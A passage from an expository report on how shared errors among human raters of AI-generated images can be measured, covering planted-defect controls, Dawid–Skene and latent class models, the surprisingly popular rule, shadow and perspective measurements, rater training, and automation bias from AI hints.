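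The random controls gave the right estimate partly by luck, because two errors almost cancelled. The detection rate was higher on the controls than in the sample, which lowered the estimate, and the false alarm rate was lower (about 3%, compared with about 6%), which raised it. Without the human relabeling, a developer would have had three very different estimates and no way to know which one to trust.

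The formula becomes unstable when the judges detect very few errors. In another collection, ImageNet-A, they caught only one of the 14 wrong labels that the volunteer found, and their detection rate was 6 percentage points above their false alarm rate. The corrected estimate was 43%, with an interval of 16% to 70%, although the volunteer called only 10% of the labels wrong. Guo reports the volunteer's figure instead.

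### The limits of planted defects

Guo's controls were real images with real labeling mistakes, and the correction still failed on similar images. Planted defects could differ from natural ones even more. An editing tool may leave a blurred patch where it removed a finger, and raters may notice the patch instead of the missing finger. The developer can reduce this problem by making similar but harmless edits to the defect-free controls, so that signs of editing no longer reveal the answer.

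A planted defect may also be too simple. A developer can easily remove one finger from a clear, well-lit hand, but an image model may produce two hands that merge behind a cup. Raters who find nearly all the missing fingers could still miss the merged hands. If the planted defects are smaller than the ones the model usually makes, raters could miss them but still catch the model's usual defects.

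People miss more defects when defects are rare, so a qualification test with 50% faulty images will probably overstate how well raters perform on a batch with 5%. Known-answer items in the daily stream give a better estimate if there are few enough of them to keep defects rare. But if planted defects make up 1% of the stream, a rater has to grade about 6,000 images to see 60 of them.

A developer who wants a detection rate for each kind of defect needs many more planted defects. Measuring a rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points takes about 96, so ten kinds would take almost a thousand. A single combined rate requires fewer, but good results on spelling mistakes could then hide poor results on shadows.

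Developers can also plant only the defects they think of, so a test with wrong finger counts, misspelled signs and swapped labels doesn't measure whether raters notice impossible reflections. If the developer holds a false belief about the subject, the answer key may even be backward. For example, a developer who thinks that summer comes from being closer to the Sun could "plant a defect" by moving Earth farther away in the northern summer. Raters would then fail the test for accepting a correct diagram.

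## Can statistics find a shared error in the ratings alone?

Known-answer items take work to prepare, but ratings are already available, so statisticians have looked for ways to estimate raters' accuracy from the ratings alone. These methods are good at finding a weak or careless rater, but they can miss an error that raters share. Some shared errors are impossible to detect with any method that uses only the ratings.

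### How the Dawid–Skene model works

Dawid and Skene published the standard model in 1979. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. Each item has a true label that nobody observes. Each rater has an error table, which gives the probability of each answer for each true label. The model also assumes that raters err independently, so among items with the same true label, knowing one rater's answer doesn't help predict another's.

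For a yes/no question about defects, a detection rate D and a false alarm rate F determine the error table. If a share π of the images is defective, the odds that a particular image is defective start at π/(1 − π). Each rater who flags the image multiplies the odds by D/F, and each rater who passes it multiplies them by (1 − D)/(1 − F).

This lets one good rater outvote two poor ones. Suppose half of all images are defective. One rater flags 95% of defective images and 5% of sound ones, while two others each flag 60% of defective images and 40% of sound ones. If the first rater flags an image and the other two pass it, the flag multiplies the odds that it is defective by 19, and each pass multiplies them by 0.67. The odds are then about 8.4 to 1, a probability of 89%, even though a majority vote would have passed the image.

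The analyst knows neither the true labels nor the error tables, so the usual method alternates between the two:

1. Label each image by majority vote.
2. Treat those labels as true and calculate each rater's error table.
3. Use the tables to recalculate the probability that each image is defective.
4. Recalculate the tables, giving each image weight according to its probability, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

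This procedure is a form of expectation maximization. Traganitis and Giannakis (2021), in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, note that it is guaranteed to reach only a local optimum, a solution that small changes cannot improve. A very different solution might fit better, so the result can depend on the starting point.

### A perfect fit with the wrong answer

Suppose three raters grade the earlier batch of 1,000 images. Each flags 95% of the obvious defects but only 5% of the subtle ones, and wrongly flags 5% of the sound images. After the first majority vote, the procedure estimates a detection rate of 95.0% and a false alarm rate of 4.6%. After further rounds, the estimates settle at 95% and 5%, with an estimated 30% of the images defective. In fact 40% are defective, and each rater detects 72.5% of them.

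The table below shows how many images of each kind would, on average, receive zero, one, two or three flags. The last column gives the numbers the model predicts from its wrong estimates.

| Flags | Obvious defects | Subtle defects | Sound images | All images | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 85.7 | 514.4 | 600.2 | 600.2 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 13.5 | 81.2 | 96.9 | 96.9 |
| 2 | 40.6 | 0.7 | 4.3 | 45.6 | 45.6 |
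| 3 | 257.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 257.3 | 257.3 |

The analyst sees only the "All images" column, and the model reproduces it exactly. As in the earlier latent-class example, the model puts the subtle defects and the sound images together in one group of 700.

The batch breaks the model's assumption that errors are independent. Among the 400 truly defective images, two raters' answers have a correlation of 0.76, because both usually flag the obvious defects and miss the subtle ones. But the answers are independent within the model's own two groups, so a test for dependence would not detect the problem.

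A more sophisticated test would not detect the shared error because, as with kappa, the ratings would follow the same pattern if the 100 subtly defective images were sound. The model's estimates would then be correct. Having 50 raters and a million images would not change this.

With only three raters, a good fit is poor evidence that the model is right. The model has seven unknowns (π and two rates per rater). Three yes/no answers form eight patterns, but only seven of their shares are free to vary because all eight must add up to 100%. Seven unknowns can usually match seven free shares, even when the model is wrong. An analyst needs at least four raters for a test of fit to be of much use.

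### When some raters see the defect

Adding one observant rater does not reveal the shared error. Suppose a fourth rater joins the three, catches 95% of the subtle defects, and has an actual false alarm rate of 5%. The model still divides the images into 300 and 700, and it still fits perfectly. It counts this rater's 95 correct flags on subtle defects as false alarms, along with 30 real false alarms, and estimates a false alarm rate of 18% (125/700), which makes the best rater on the panel look like the worst.

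A second observant rater would change this. The two would flag about 92 of the same images in the group of 700, whereas the model would predict about 22 if their flags there were independent. The analyst would know that these two raters respond to something that the others ignore, but not whether it is a real defect or an illusion that only those two share.

The ratings alone also can't show which group is defective, because swapping the two groups and each rater's D and F leaves the predicted ratings unchanged. Analysts usually choose between the two solutions by assuming that raters do better than chance. That assumption selects the wrong solution when 90% of raters hold a false belief about a diagram, as in the earlier example. The model would then label correct diagrams as faulty and score the 10% of raters who know the truth as wrong.

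Traganitis and Giannakis face the same choice when they look for raters who deliberately sabotage a project. Their method can split raters into two groups by how often they agree with one another, but the analyst needs outside information to decide which group is honest. That information can be either one trusted rater or an assumption that most raters are honest. Raters who share a false belief are honest but wrong, so trusting the majority would fail. One rater known to be reliable on that subject could show which group is right.

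### A third group of images

If each rater flags 20% of the subtle defects instead of 5%, those defects are no longer flagged at the same rate as sound images, and a large enough panel can reveal the difference. With ten raters, about 39 of the 1,000 images would receive between three and six flags, while a model with only two groups would predict about 21. The analyst could then add a third group to the model and find that it contains about 100 images, each with a 20% chance of a flag from any rater.

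The ratings still would not show whether these images are defective. They could have defects that raters usually miss, in which case 40% of the batch is defective and the detection rate is 76%. They could also be sound images with an odd feature, such as an unusual but possible hand position, that raters sometimes mistake for a defect. In that case, 30% of the batch is defective, the detection rate is 95%, and the false alarm rate is 7%.

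Even so, the third group helps the developer choose which images to check. About three-quarters of the images with exactly three flags would belong to it, so measuring or carefully inspecting a few dozen of them would soon show which explanation was right.

### Lessons from medical tests

Medical statisticians work on the same problem when they compare several imperfect tests for a disease without a perfect test, or gold standard, to check them against. Patients correspond to images, and tests to raters. Two tests that detect the same antibodies may miss the same patients, just as two raters may miss the same defects. Researchers have studied the effects of these shared errors in simulations, where they set the true answers themselves.

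In *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (2023), Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues simulated groups of 500 people, half of them infected. Each of five tests had about a 65% chance of detecting infection in a typical infected person. Four resembled antibody tests and had a false alarm rate of about 10%. The fifth, with a rate of 1%, resembled a culture test, in which a laboratory tries to grow the bacteria from a sample.

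In one version, the four antibody tests tended to miss the same infected people, while the culture test made its errors independently. A model that assumed all five tests made their errors independently overestimated the culture test's false alarm rate. Its 95% intervals should contain the true value about 95% of the time, but they did so in only 8.3% of the simulated groups. When the model allowed for the dependence, the figure rose to 96.9%. The first model misjudged the culture test because that test did not share the others' errors, much like the observant fourth rater.

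A model that treated the culture test as perfect did worse still. It overestimated the antibody tests' false alarm rates by 10 to 20 percentage points, and none of its intervals for those rates contained the true value. The culture test missed about a third of the infections, so whenever an antibody test caught one of these, the model counted it as a false alarm. A developer who treats a single expert's grades as the truth takes the same risk.

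Keddie and colleagues also reanalyzed real results from 320 patients in Thailand with suspected melioidosis, a bacterial infection. All five tests were positive for 69 patients, but the independence model predicted only 49. A model that allowed for dependence between tests in both infected and uninfected people predicted 65. Shared errors can therefore show up in the data as more unanimous results than independent errors would produce.

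A better fit still did not determine how accurate the tests were. The model with dependence only among infected people predicted the data almost as well as the one with dependence among both infected and uninfected people, but the first estimated one antibody test's false alarm rate at 26% and the second at 35%.

### Can tests of fit find the dependent pair?

An analyst could fit the independence model first, see where it fails, and correct it there. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones, 2024) evaluated this approach using four simulated diagnostic tests. Two of the tests made dependent errors on people with the disease, and the other two did not. The study covered 504 combinations of accuracy, disease frequency, sample size and strength of dependence, with 1,000 data sets for each.

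Three common checks detected a problem with the model in 65% to 74% of cases, but they identified the dependent pair of tests in only 10% to 12%. In 50% to 65% of cases, they wrongly flagged the third and fourth tests, which were independent of each other.

This happened because the model tended to fit the pair with the highest agreement. In one setting, all four tests had a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10%. The dependent pair agreed on 87% of patients, and the model came close, at 86%, by overestimating the accuracy of those two tests. As a result, it predicted that the other two would agree on 79% of patients, when they agreed on 82%. The checks then indicated a problem with the independent pair.

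Across all the settings, the model overestimated the detection rates of the dependent tests by a median of 9.4 percentage points. Its 95% intervals for these rates contained the true values only about 18% of the time. With 5,000 patients, that fell to about 5%, because larger samples made the intervals narrower without moving them closer to the true values.

The checks worked in a few settings, mainly when the two independent tests were far more accurate than the dependent ones. The equivalent in image grading would be a panel with two excellent raters whose errors are unrelated. A developer who could identify such raters in advance would have less need for the model.

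Statistics can do more when the analyst knows which tests depend on each other. In *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026) simulated four situations, three drawn from real studies of HIV, tuberculosis and the parasitic disease visceral leishmaniasis. Adding terms to the model for the dependent pairs of tests generally reduced the bias. In one of the leishmaniasis simulations, the remaining bias fell by nearly half when the sample grew from 2,000 to 5,000 people, while the bias of the model without these terms hardly changed.

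Another model started with a term for every possible pair of tests and used a statistical penalty to shrink the unnecessary terms toward zero. With 2,000 people, it always found the one dependent pair in the HIV simulation, but it also wrongly reported 13% to 17% of the independent pairs as dependent. In the most complex situation, where four of five tests were dependent in both sick and healthy people, it found the right pairs only 13% to 15% of the time.

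In the HIV simulation, the independence model fit the data poorly, yet its estimates of accuracy were unbiased. The model of the 1,000 images fits perfectly, but its estimates are badly biased. A test of fit therefore can't reliably show whether a model's estimates of accuracy are biased.

Medical statisticians can often use biology to decide which tests are likely to fail together. They also tend to have at least one test that works differently from the rest. A panel of people who look at the same image and follow the same instructions may have no member who judges differently from the rest, so the problem is probably harder in image grading than in these simulations.

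### Linking errors to features of the image

A model can do more if it has information about the images and some correct answers. Kamar, Kapoor and Horvitz (2015), in *Identifying and Accounting for Task-Dependent Bias in Crowdsourcing*, tested this idea on Galaxy Zoo 2, a project in which volunteers classify photographs of galaxies. They used 2.5 million answers from 46,000 volunteers about 91,000 galaxies. The volunteers judged whether each image showed a smooth galaxy, a disk or an artifact.

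The volunteers shared a large error. On 23% of the galaxies, the majority answer of 20 people differed from the reference answer. Astronomers had already traced much of the bias to three measurable features, including the galaxy's size. Across much of the size range, the majority chose "smooth" too rarely.

Dawid and Skene's model gives a rater the same error table for every image. Kamar and colleagues instead let the table depend on 52 features that software had measured in each image. For a yes/no question, the detection rate in such a model would be

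D(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + w₅₂x₅₂))

The x values are the image's features. The model learns b and the weights w. A second equation of the same form gives the false alarm rate. If raters often miss defects in small objects, for example, the weight for object size will be positive, and the model will treat a "no defect" answer about a small object as weaker evidence.

Most volunteers had classified too few galaxies for the model to learn much about them individually. The most accurate version therefore combined a personal table for each volunteer with a feature-dependent table for the whole population. It relied more on the personal table when a volunteer had given many answers.

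In a run with 1,000 galaxies, Kamar and colleagues gave the model the correct answers for half of them and tested it on the rest. Majority vote was right for about 76% of the test galaxies, and the model was right for about 94%. The model corrected three-quarters of the majority's mistakes and introduced one new mistake. Its advantage depended on having some correct answers and grew as the researchers supplied more. In trials with 100 galaxies, the model improved faster when it selected the galaxies with the least certain predictions for an expert to label.

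More votes did not make up for the missing information. When the number of votes per galaxy rose above three, the Dawid–Skene model became less accurate, while the models that used features became more accurate because the extra votes helped them learn how the features affected people's answers.

The 94% needs some caution because the reference answers were volunteers' votes that astronomers had corrected with a procedure designed around the known biases, not independent measurements of each galaxy. The model received the same kind of features, so it may partly have learned to imitate that procedure. Its success shows that a model can learn a systematic correction from examples, but the accuracy of that correction depends on the astronomers.

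Developers of image models could look for similar features. For charts, the slope of the lines is an obvious candidate because of the sine illusion. For photographs, software could record the size of each hand or whether two hands overlap.

This helps more when the features separate good images from bad ones well. Suppose that 200 of the 700 images without an obvious defect show overlapping hands, and that these 200 include 80 of the 100 images with subtle defects. Given enough correct answers, a model would estimate a 40% chance of a defect for each image in this group and a 4% chance for each of the other 500. It could then correctly estimate that 40% of the whole batch is defective.

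But it would still label all 200 images as sound, because each has only a 40% chance of being defective and the raters' answers add no information about subtle defects. The developer would have to inspect those images again using a better method. Checking 200 images to find 80 defects is much more efficient than checking all 700 to find 100.

### Asking raters what others will say

Another approach also asks each rater to predict what share of the other raters will give each answer. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more popular than people predicted.

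One of their examples is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because Philadelphia is large and famous, and they expect almost everyone to agree. The people who say no probably know that the capital is Harrisburg, and they expect to be in the minority. "No" therefore gets more votes than people predicted on average, so the rule selects it.

The same can happen with an image. Suppose raters know from experience that 20% of people flag a certain kind of defect when it is present and 5% flag it when the image is sound. Before they look, they think there is a 30% chance that this image has the defect. A rater who notices something wrong raises that estimate to 63%, votes "defective", and predicts that 14.5% of raters will do the same. A rater who notices nothing wrong lowers it to 27%, votes "sound", and predicts that 9% will vote "defective".

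If the image is defective, 20% of raters flag it, while raters predict on average that about 10% will. "Defective" is more popular than predicted, so it wins despite being the minority answer. If the image is sound, 5% flag it and the average prediction is about 9%, so "sound" wins.

Prelec and colleagues prove that the rule gives the right answer if the panel is very large and raters receive their evidence independently, know how people tend to vote when each answer is true, and update their beliefs correctly. Each rater's prediction then falls between the vote expected if the image is defective and the vote expected if it is sound. The actual vote lies at one end of that range, so the average prediction underestimates the vote for the correct answer.

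Asking raters how confident they are cannot replace these predictions. Prelec and colleagues prove that two questions can produce the same votes and confidence ratings but have different correct answers. The Dawid–Skene model has the same kind of limit with the 1,000 images.

The number of raters matters a great deal. The table below applies the rule to the example with different panel sizes.

| Raters | Defective images judged defective | Sound images judged defective |
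|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 23% |
| 20 | 93% | 26% |
| 100 | 99.8% | 3% |

With five raters, a single flag is more than predicted, so the rule simply selects every image with at least one flag. With 20 raters, it selects every image with at least two, and images without errors often receive two by accident. Few developers would pay 100 people to grade each image, though they might for a small, important test set.

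### Evidence for the rule

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items and found that it made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote. The reduction was 48% on questions about state capitals and 14% on 80 general-knowledge questions. Each state-capital question named the state's largest city, so these questions were likely to produce the kind of error that the rule corrects.

Two of the tests used images. In one, 25 dermatologists each judged 60 of 80 photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant, and biopsies supplied the correct answers. The rule's answers agreed with the biopsies better than the majority's did, as measured by kappa. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because each group had only 12 or 13 dermatologists.

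In the other test, 20 art professionals and 20 graduate students estimated the market prices of 90 artworks from pictures. Both groups assumed that expensive works were rare, and voting made this bias stronger. The average professional had a 30% chance of recognizing that a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000, but their majority vote had only a 10% chance. The rule removed the bias by labeling a work expensive with about 25% of the votes instead of 50%.

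Graders who expect defects to be rare may similarly lean toward "sound". However, a price is not visible in a picture, and neither experiment tested whether people overlooked a detail. The results are more relevant to raters who see an image correctly but judge it with the wrong background knowledge.

In image grading, the rule may be most useful when many raters share a false belief. Suppose only 10% of raters know that a bicycle's chain does not go around the front wheel. If they realize that this mistake is common, they will predict that few others share their answer. Raters who hold the false belief will expect nearly everyone to agree with them. The average prediction for the correct answer could then be below its actual share of 10%, and the rule would select it.

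Details that people overlook are harder to catch, because a rater who notices a missing finger may think it is obvious. In the example where 20% of raters flag the image, suppose those raters predict that 90% of people will flag it, while the rest predict 5%. The average prediction is 22%, so "defective" is less popular than expected and loses. Raters who answer "50%" because they find the prediction too difficult have a similar effect. If more than a quarter of raters did this and the others still predicted 10% on average, the average would exceed 20% and the majority's answer would win.

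The rule can't reliably detect a defect that almost nobody sees. In the batch of 1,000 images, raters who knew how people vote would predict a 5% flag rate both for images with subtle defects and for sound ones, so neither answer would be surprisingly popular except by chance.

The problem would be worse if raters didn't know about their blind spot. If they believed that people catch 95% of all defects and that 30% of images have one, they would predict on average that about 11% of raters would flag a subtly defective image. Only 5% actually would, so the rule would confirm the majority's wrong answer that the image is sound.

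## Do measuring tools and AI assistance help raters see what they miss?

Developers can't find a defect from ratings alone if almost no rater sees it, so they have to change what raters see. They can replace a visual impression with a measurement, as OpenAI did with the lines that made the robot hand's depth easy to judge, or have an AI model point out suspected defects. A measurement can correct an error that all raters make, but showing every rater the same hint can also lead them all to make a new one.

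### Checking shadows and reflections with straight lines

People are poor at judging shadows by eye, but they can often check them with a ruler. A point on an object, its shadow and the light source all lie on one straight line. Farid explains in *Photo forensics from lighting shadows and reflections* that these lines stay straight in a picture unless the lens distorts them. A rater can draw a line from each shadow point through the matching point on the object. If the scene has a single light, all the lines must meet at the light's position in the picture, which is often outside the frame.

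Two lines nearly always cross somewhere, so the test usually needs at least three. If the light is behind the camera, the rater finds where the lines meet by extending them past the shadows instead of past the objects.

The test for reflections is almost the same. Lines from points on an object to their reflections in a flat mirror are all perpendicular to the mirror, so they are parallel. In a picture taken at an angle to the mirror, these lines converge at a vanishing point, as railroad tracks do. A rater can join several points to their reflections and check that the lines meet at one point.

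Farid lists three practical problems. Raters need points they can match, such as the corner of a cube or the tip of a cone. Lens distortion can bend the lines. When the lines are nearly parallel, a tiny error moves their crossing point a long way. Shadows in sunlight can produce nearly parallel lines, especially when the sun is directly to one side of the camera.

A rater who expects lines to cross at an exact point could reject a correct picture, because a small error in placing a line can move the crossing point thousands of pixels. Suppose two lines start 1,000 pixels apart and converge at an angle of 2 degrees, so that they cross about 28,600 pixels away. If one line is 115 pixels long and the rater misplaces one end by a pixel, the line turns by half a degree, and the crossing point moves to about 22,900 or 38,200 pixels away, depending on the direction of the error.

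### When the matching point is uncertain

*Exposing photo manipulation with inconsistent shadows* (Kee, O'Brien and Farid, 2013) describes a method that doesn't require matching a point in a shadow to the exact point on the object that cast it. The analyst picks a point in the shadow and draws a wedge from it, wide enough to cover every part of the object that could have cast it. The light must be somewhere in that wedge. On a rounded surface, the boundary between the lit and dark sides shows only that the light must be on the bright side of a line.

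Each edge of a wedge, and each of these boundary lines, gives one inequality:

n · x − n · p ≥ 0

Here x is the unknown position of the light in the picture, p is a point on the edge, and n is an arrow at right angles to the edge that points to the allowed side. A program looks for a position that satisfies all the inequalities, and also tries the reversed inequalities in case the light is behind the camera. If neither set has a solution, the shadows conflict.

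A single constraint rules out little. In simulations, the median share of randomly placed lights that satisfied the constraints was 73% with one constraint, 25% with three, and 1% with 20. Kee and colleagues also simulated about a million composites of objects lit from different directions. With ten constraints, the test caught 80% of the composites only when the two light directions differed by at least 100 degrees. With 50 constraints, a difference of 10 degrees was enough. The test never rejected a consistent scene.

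The shadow test also found no problem with the shadows in a famous photograph of the 1969 moon landing, which conspiracy theorists had called impossible. Graders could use the test to avoid rejecting correct shadows that look odd.

Wedges also solve the problem of nearly parallel lines, because they can overlap at any distance. But the test requires one dominant light. In a room with two lamps, each lamp's shadows point to a different place, so a rater who combined the two sets of shadows could reject a correct picture.

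An incorrect shadow can still pass the test. Kee and colleagues distorted a toy robot's shadow by moving its points along the lines that led to the light, and the result passed. An apple that they rotated without changing its shadow also passed, because the wedge around the apple was so wide.

### Removing perspective from a flat surface

Perspective also makes distances hard to judge. A rater can remove it from a flat surface, such as a floor or a wall, with a formula called a homography:

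X = (ax + by + c) / (gx + hy + 1)

Y = (dx + ey + f) / (gx + hy + 1)

A point at (x, y) in the picture is at (X, Y) on the surface as seen from straight above or straight in front. The formula has eight unknowns, a to h, and each point whose true position is known gives two equations, so four such points are enough if no three of them are on one line.

Suppose a generated picture shows a soccer field from behind one goal. The near goal line is 100 millimeters wide in the picture. The far one is 50 millimeters wide, centered, and 50 millimeters higher up. If the rater measures from the near left corner and counts the field's width and length as 1 each, the four corners give

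X = (x − 0.5y) / (100 − y)

Y = y / (100 − y)

The halfway line should be where Y is 0.5, which is 33.3 millimeters above the near goal line in the picture. A line drawn at 25 millimeters, halfway up the field in the picture, would be only a third of the way along the real field. Raters who expect the halfway line there would accept this mistake and reject a correct image.

The method works only for points on the surface, so it can't measure a player's height. It is also less precise at a distance. In this example, a one-millimeter error in the picture corresponds to 1% of the field's length at the near end and 4% at the far end. A homography will fit the four reference points perfectly even if the image model drew one in the wrong place, so only additional points can reveal such a mistake.

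### Rulers, counts and overlays for diagrams

Charts are easier to measure because they have a scale. If the 0 mark on a chart's axis is at pixel 600 and the 100 mark is at pixel 100, each unit is five pixels high. A bar whose top is at pixel 385 then shows 43. If the prompt asked for 40, the rater has found an error that would be easy to miss by eye. On a logarithmic axis, the same calculation works with the logarithms of the values.

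Other charts need different measurements:

- For a pie chart, the rater measures angles. Each percentage point is 3.6 degrees, so a 30% slice should span 108 degrees.
- For a stacked bar, the rater measures the top and bottom of each segment and subtracts.
- For circles that show values by area, the rater squares the diameters before comparing them.
- For the gap between two curves, the rater holds the ruler vertically, which avoids the sine illusion.

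As with the soccer field, the reference marks need checking too. Two marks set the scale, but the marks on a generated chart may be unevenly spaced, so the rater should measure at least one more.

Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues found pie charts whose percentages didn't add up to 100, receipts whose totals didn't match the listed prices, and legends that didn't match the plotted data. Raters could catch the first two just by adding up the printed numbers, and the third by carefully comparing the legend with the data.

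Raters can click on each object as they count, so that they don't skip one or count it twice. The clicks also leave a record that another person can check, such as four or five marked fingers instead of a note that "the hand looks normal." Zooming in helps raters see small details, but it can hide inconsistencies across the whole picture, such as two shadows that point in conflicting directions.

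Raters can check a whole chart at once with an overlay. The developer draws a correct version from the source data, makes it partly transparent, and lays it over the generated chart with the axes aligned. Any bar or curve in the wrong place shows up as a double edge. The overlay can be no more accurate than the source data, and it doesn't help with diagrams that have many correct layouts, such as a drawing of the water cycle.

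### Can people learn to use the tools?

A tool helps only if raters can use it correctly. Kee and colleagues tested theirs on five people with some photo-editing experience. After an hour of instruction, all five completed the analysis of a test picture, taking 30 minutes on average. One used an invalid constraint, but he recognized the mistake when the researchers asked about it and finished without it.

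This was an informal trial with no comparison group, so it shows people can learn the method but doesn't measure how much more accurate it makes them. The method worked on several of the computer-generated scenes from Farid and Bravo's study, in which observers did little better than chance. It still relies on people to match shadows with objects. Kee and colleagues argue that this is a far more objective question than whether a shadow looks right, and a second analyst can check each match.

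The main drawback of the shadow test is time. Annotators for *ImagenWorld* spent 30 to 90 seconds on each image. At 30 minutes per image, testing 1,000 images would take 500 hours, so a developer would probably use the test only on a small sample or on disputed images.

### Training people to spot generated faces

Researchers have run larger experiments on teaching people to recognize AI-generated faces. This is a different task from grading, but some of the signs people learn, such as a misshapen ear or a tooth in the middle of the mouth, are also defects that a grader should report.

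Rehman, Meier and colleagues (2025), in *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, randomly assigned 184 people to a training group or a control group. Everyone judged 16 faces, half of them real, and then 16 more. Between the two sets, the training group learned to examine a face region by region and look for typical flaws in skin, symmetry, accessories and background. The control group could take a five-minute break.

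| | Generated faces detected | Real faces wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Training group, before | 57% | 22% |
| Training group, after | 79% | 37% |
| Control group, before | 58% | 21% |
| Control group, after | 58% | 22% |

Overall accuracy in the training group rose by only 3.7 percentage points, because people caught more fakes but also rejected more real faces. The training made people somewhat better at telling the faces apart (d′ rose from about 0.94 to 1.15) and much more willing to call a face fake (c fell from 0.30 to −0.24). Both measures are calculated from these averages.

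The most interesting result for shared errors is that, in the second half, the control group detected only 24% of faces from StyleGAN2, an older type of image generator, while the training group detected 63%. If every such face were equally difficult, a majority of 11 independent raters would catch about 3% of them without training and 82% with it. By the same calculation, training would raise the majority's false alarm rate on real faces from about 2% to 18%. But each half contained only four StyleGAN2 faces, and Rehman and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions from so few.

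Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, used a newer generator, StyleGAN3, and a training session of about five minutes. Untrained members of the public had a d′ of −0.49, meaning they judged generated faces to be real more often than actual photographs. A separate, trained group had a d′ of −0.07, not significantly different from guessing. Among "super-recognizers", people with an exceptional ability to recognize faces, d′ was 0.02 without training and 0.74 with it.

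The training removed an error that most people shared, but ordinary participants still couldn't detect the fakes. Their accuracy was more than 10 percentage points higher with training on 47 of the 80 generated faces, but lower on nine. Trained people also took longer to answer, so some of the improvement may have come from looking longer.

Earlier results are mixed too. Gray and colleagues describe one experiment in which training and feedback raised accuracy by about 10%, and another in which three kinds of training produced no statistically significant gain. Developers who train graders this way should test them on images without defects as well as defective ones, because a higher detection rate may only mean that the graders have become more suspicious.

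### How a list of suggestions can mislead raters

AI assistance could save graders from having to search the whole image. In *ImagenWorld*, Gemini-2.5-Flash listed the expected objects, and a technique called Set-of-Mark divided the image into numbered regions. Annotators ticked the objects and regions that had problems. If neither set of suggestions covered a problem, they could switch to a manual mode and describe it or draw a box around it.

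This makes some defects much easier to report than others. The model made its list from the prompt and any source or reference images, so an unrequested object, such as a second moon, would not be on it. Annotators could still select the region with the extra moon, but they would have to notice it on their own.

The option "None" was also ambiguous. According to the instructions, it could mean either that there was no problem or that the problem wasn't on the list. Annotators had to name or describe a problem if they gave a score below 5, but a perfect score needed no explanation, so someone in a hurry could finish faster by giving full marks.

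The list could also affect the comparison between people and the automated grader, because Gemini-2.5-Flash both made the list and graded the images. If the model missed part of a prompt when making the list, it might miss the same part when grading, and annotators who relied on the list would then agree with its mistake. Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues did not compare ratings with and without the list, so the size of this effect is unknown.

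Hints can raise the average detection rate and still create a shared error. Suppose raters working alone each catch 60% of a certain kind of defect, and their misses are independent. An AI model then highlights 80% of these defects. Raters catch 95% of the highlighted ones but only 30% of the others, because they have stopped searching the rest of the image.

| | No hints | Hints from the start | Unaided rating first, then hints |
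|---|---|---|---|
| Average detection rate | 60% | 82% | 88% |
| Agreement between two raters on defective images | 52% | 84% | 83% |
| Defects that all three raters miss | 6.4% | 6.9% | 1.3% |
| Defects that all five raters miss | 1.0% | 3.4% | 0.2% |

With hints from the start, each rater catches more defects and the raters agree more often. But five raters together miss over three times as many defects as they would without hints, because nearly all their misses are on the same images, the ones the model failed to highlight. The last column describes a possible remedy, which depends on how people respond to wrong hints.

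### How often people follow wrong hints

The clearest experiments come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (X-ray images of the breast), each shown with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI system, but the researchers had chosen them. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

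| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, correct suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group gave correct ratings less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong, so a majority vote would often have been wrong too. Real systems may be wrong less often than 12 times in 40, which would reduce such errors but could also make people trust the suggestions more.

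*ImagenWorld*'s suggestions and other highlighted regions are closer to the marks in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers searched 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) with and without marks from an AI system. On scans where the marks were false, inexperienced readers rated the scan "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without the marks, but in only 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings either way. Both groups were small, but the results suggest that expertise can protect people from false hints.

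AI support can also make people miss things. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, AI support cut radiologists' reading time by 38% and raised the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared by 28%, but it lowered their detection rate by 7%. Such support could be a poor choice for a developer who mainly wants to find overlooked defects.

Warnings may not be enough to prevent over-reliance on AI. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed incorrect AI advice even after learning that the system was unreliable.

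### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested whether the form of the hint matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, they asked online workers to check the accuracy of sentences written by an AI model. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict with a confidence score. Different groups saw different parts of this output, along with warnings that it could be misleading.

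The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence. Its verdicts on them were right about 60% of the time, compared with 69.3% for unaided workers and 73.3% for workers who saw only the search results and quotations. No other form of assistance produced a statistically significant improvement.

The reason is that the effect of assistance depended on whether the assistant's verdict was right. When it was right, workers who saw the evidence scored 79.3%, compared with 71.3% for unaided workers. When it was wrong, they scored 64.0%, compared with 61.5%, which was not a significant difference. Workers who also saw the reasoning and the verdict scored 84% to 86% when the assistant was right, but significantly worse than unaided workers when it was wrong. The verdict alone did not cause a significant drop, but adding reasoning or a confidence score misled people, perhaps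 by making the verdict more convincing.

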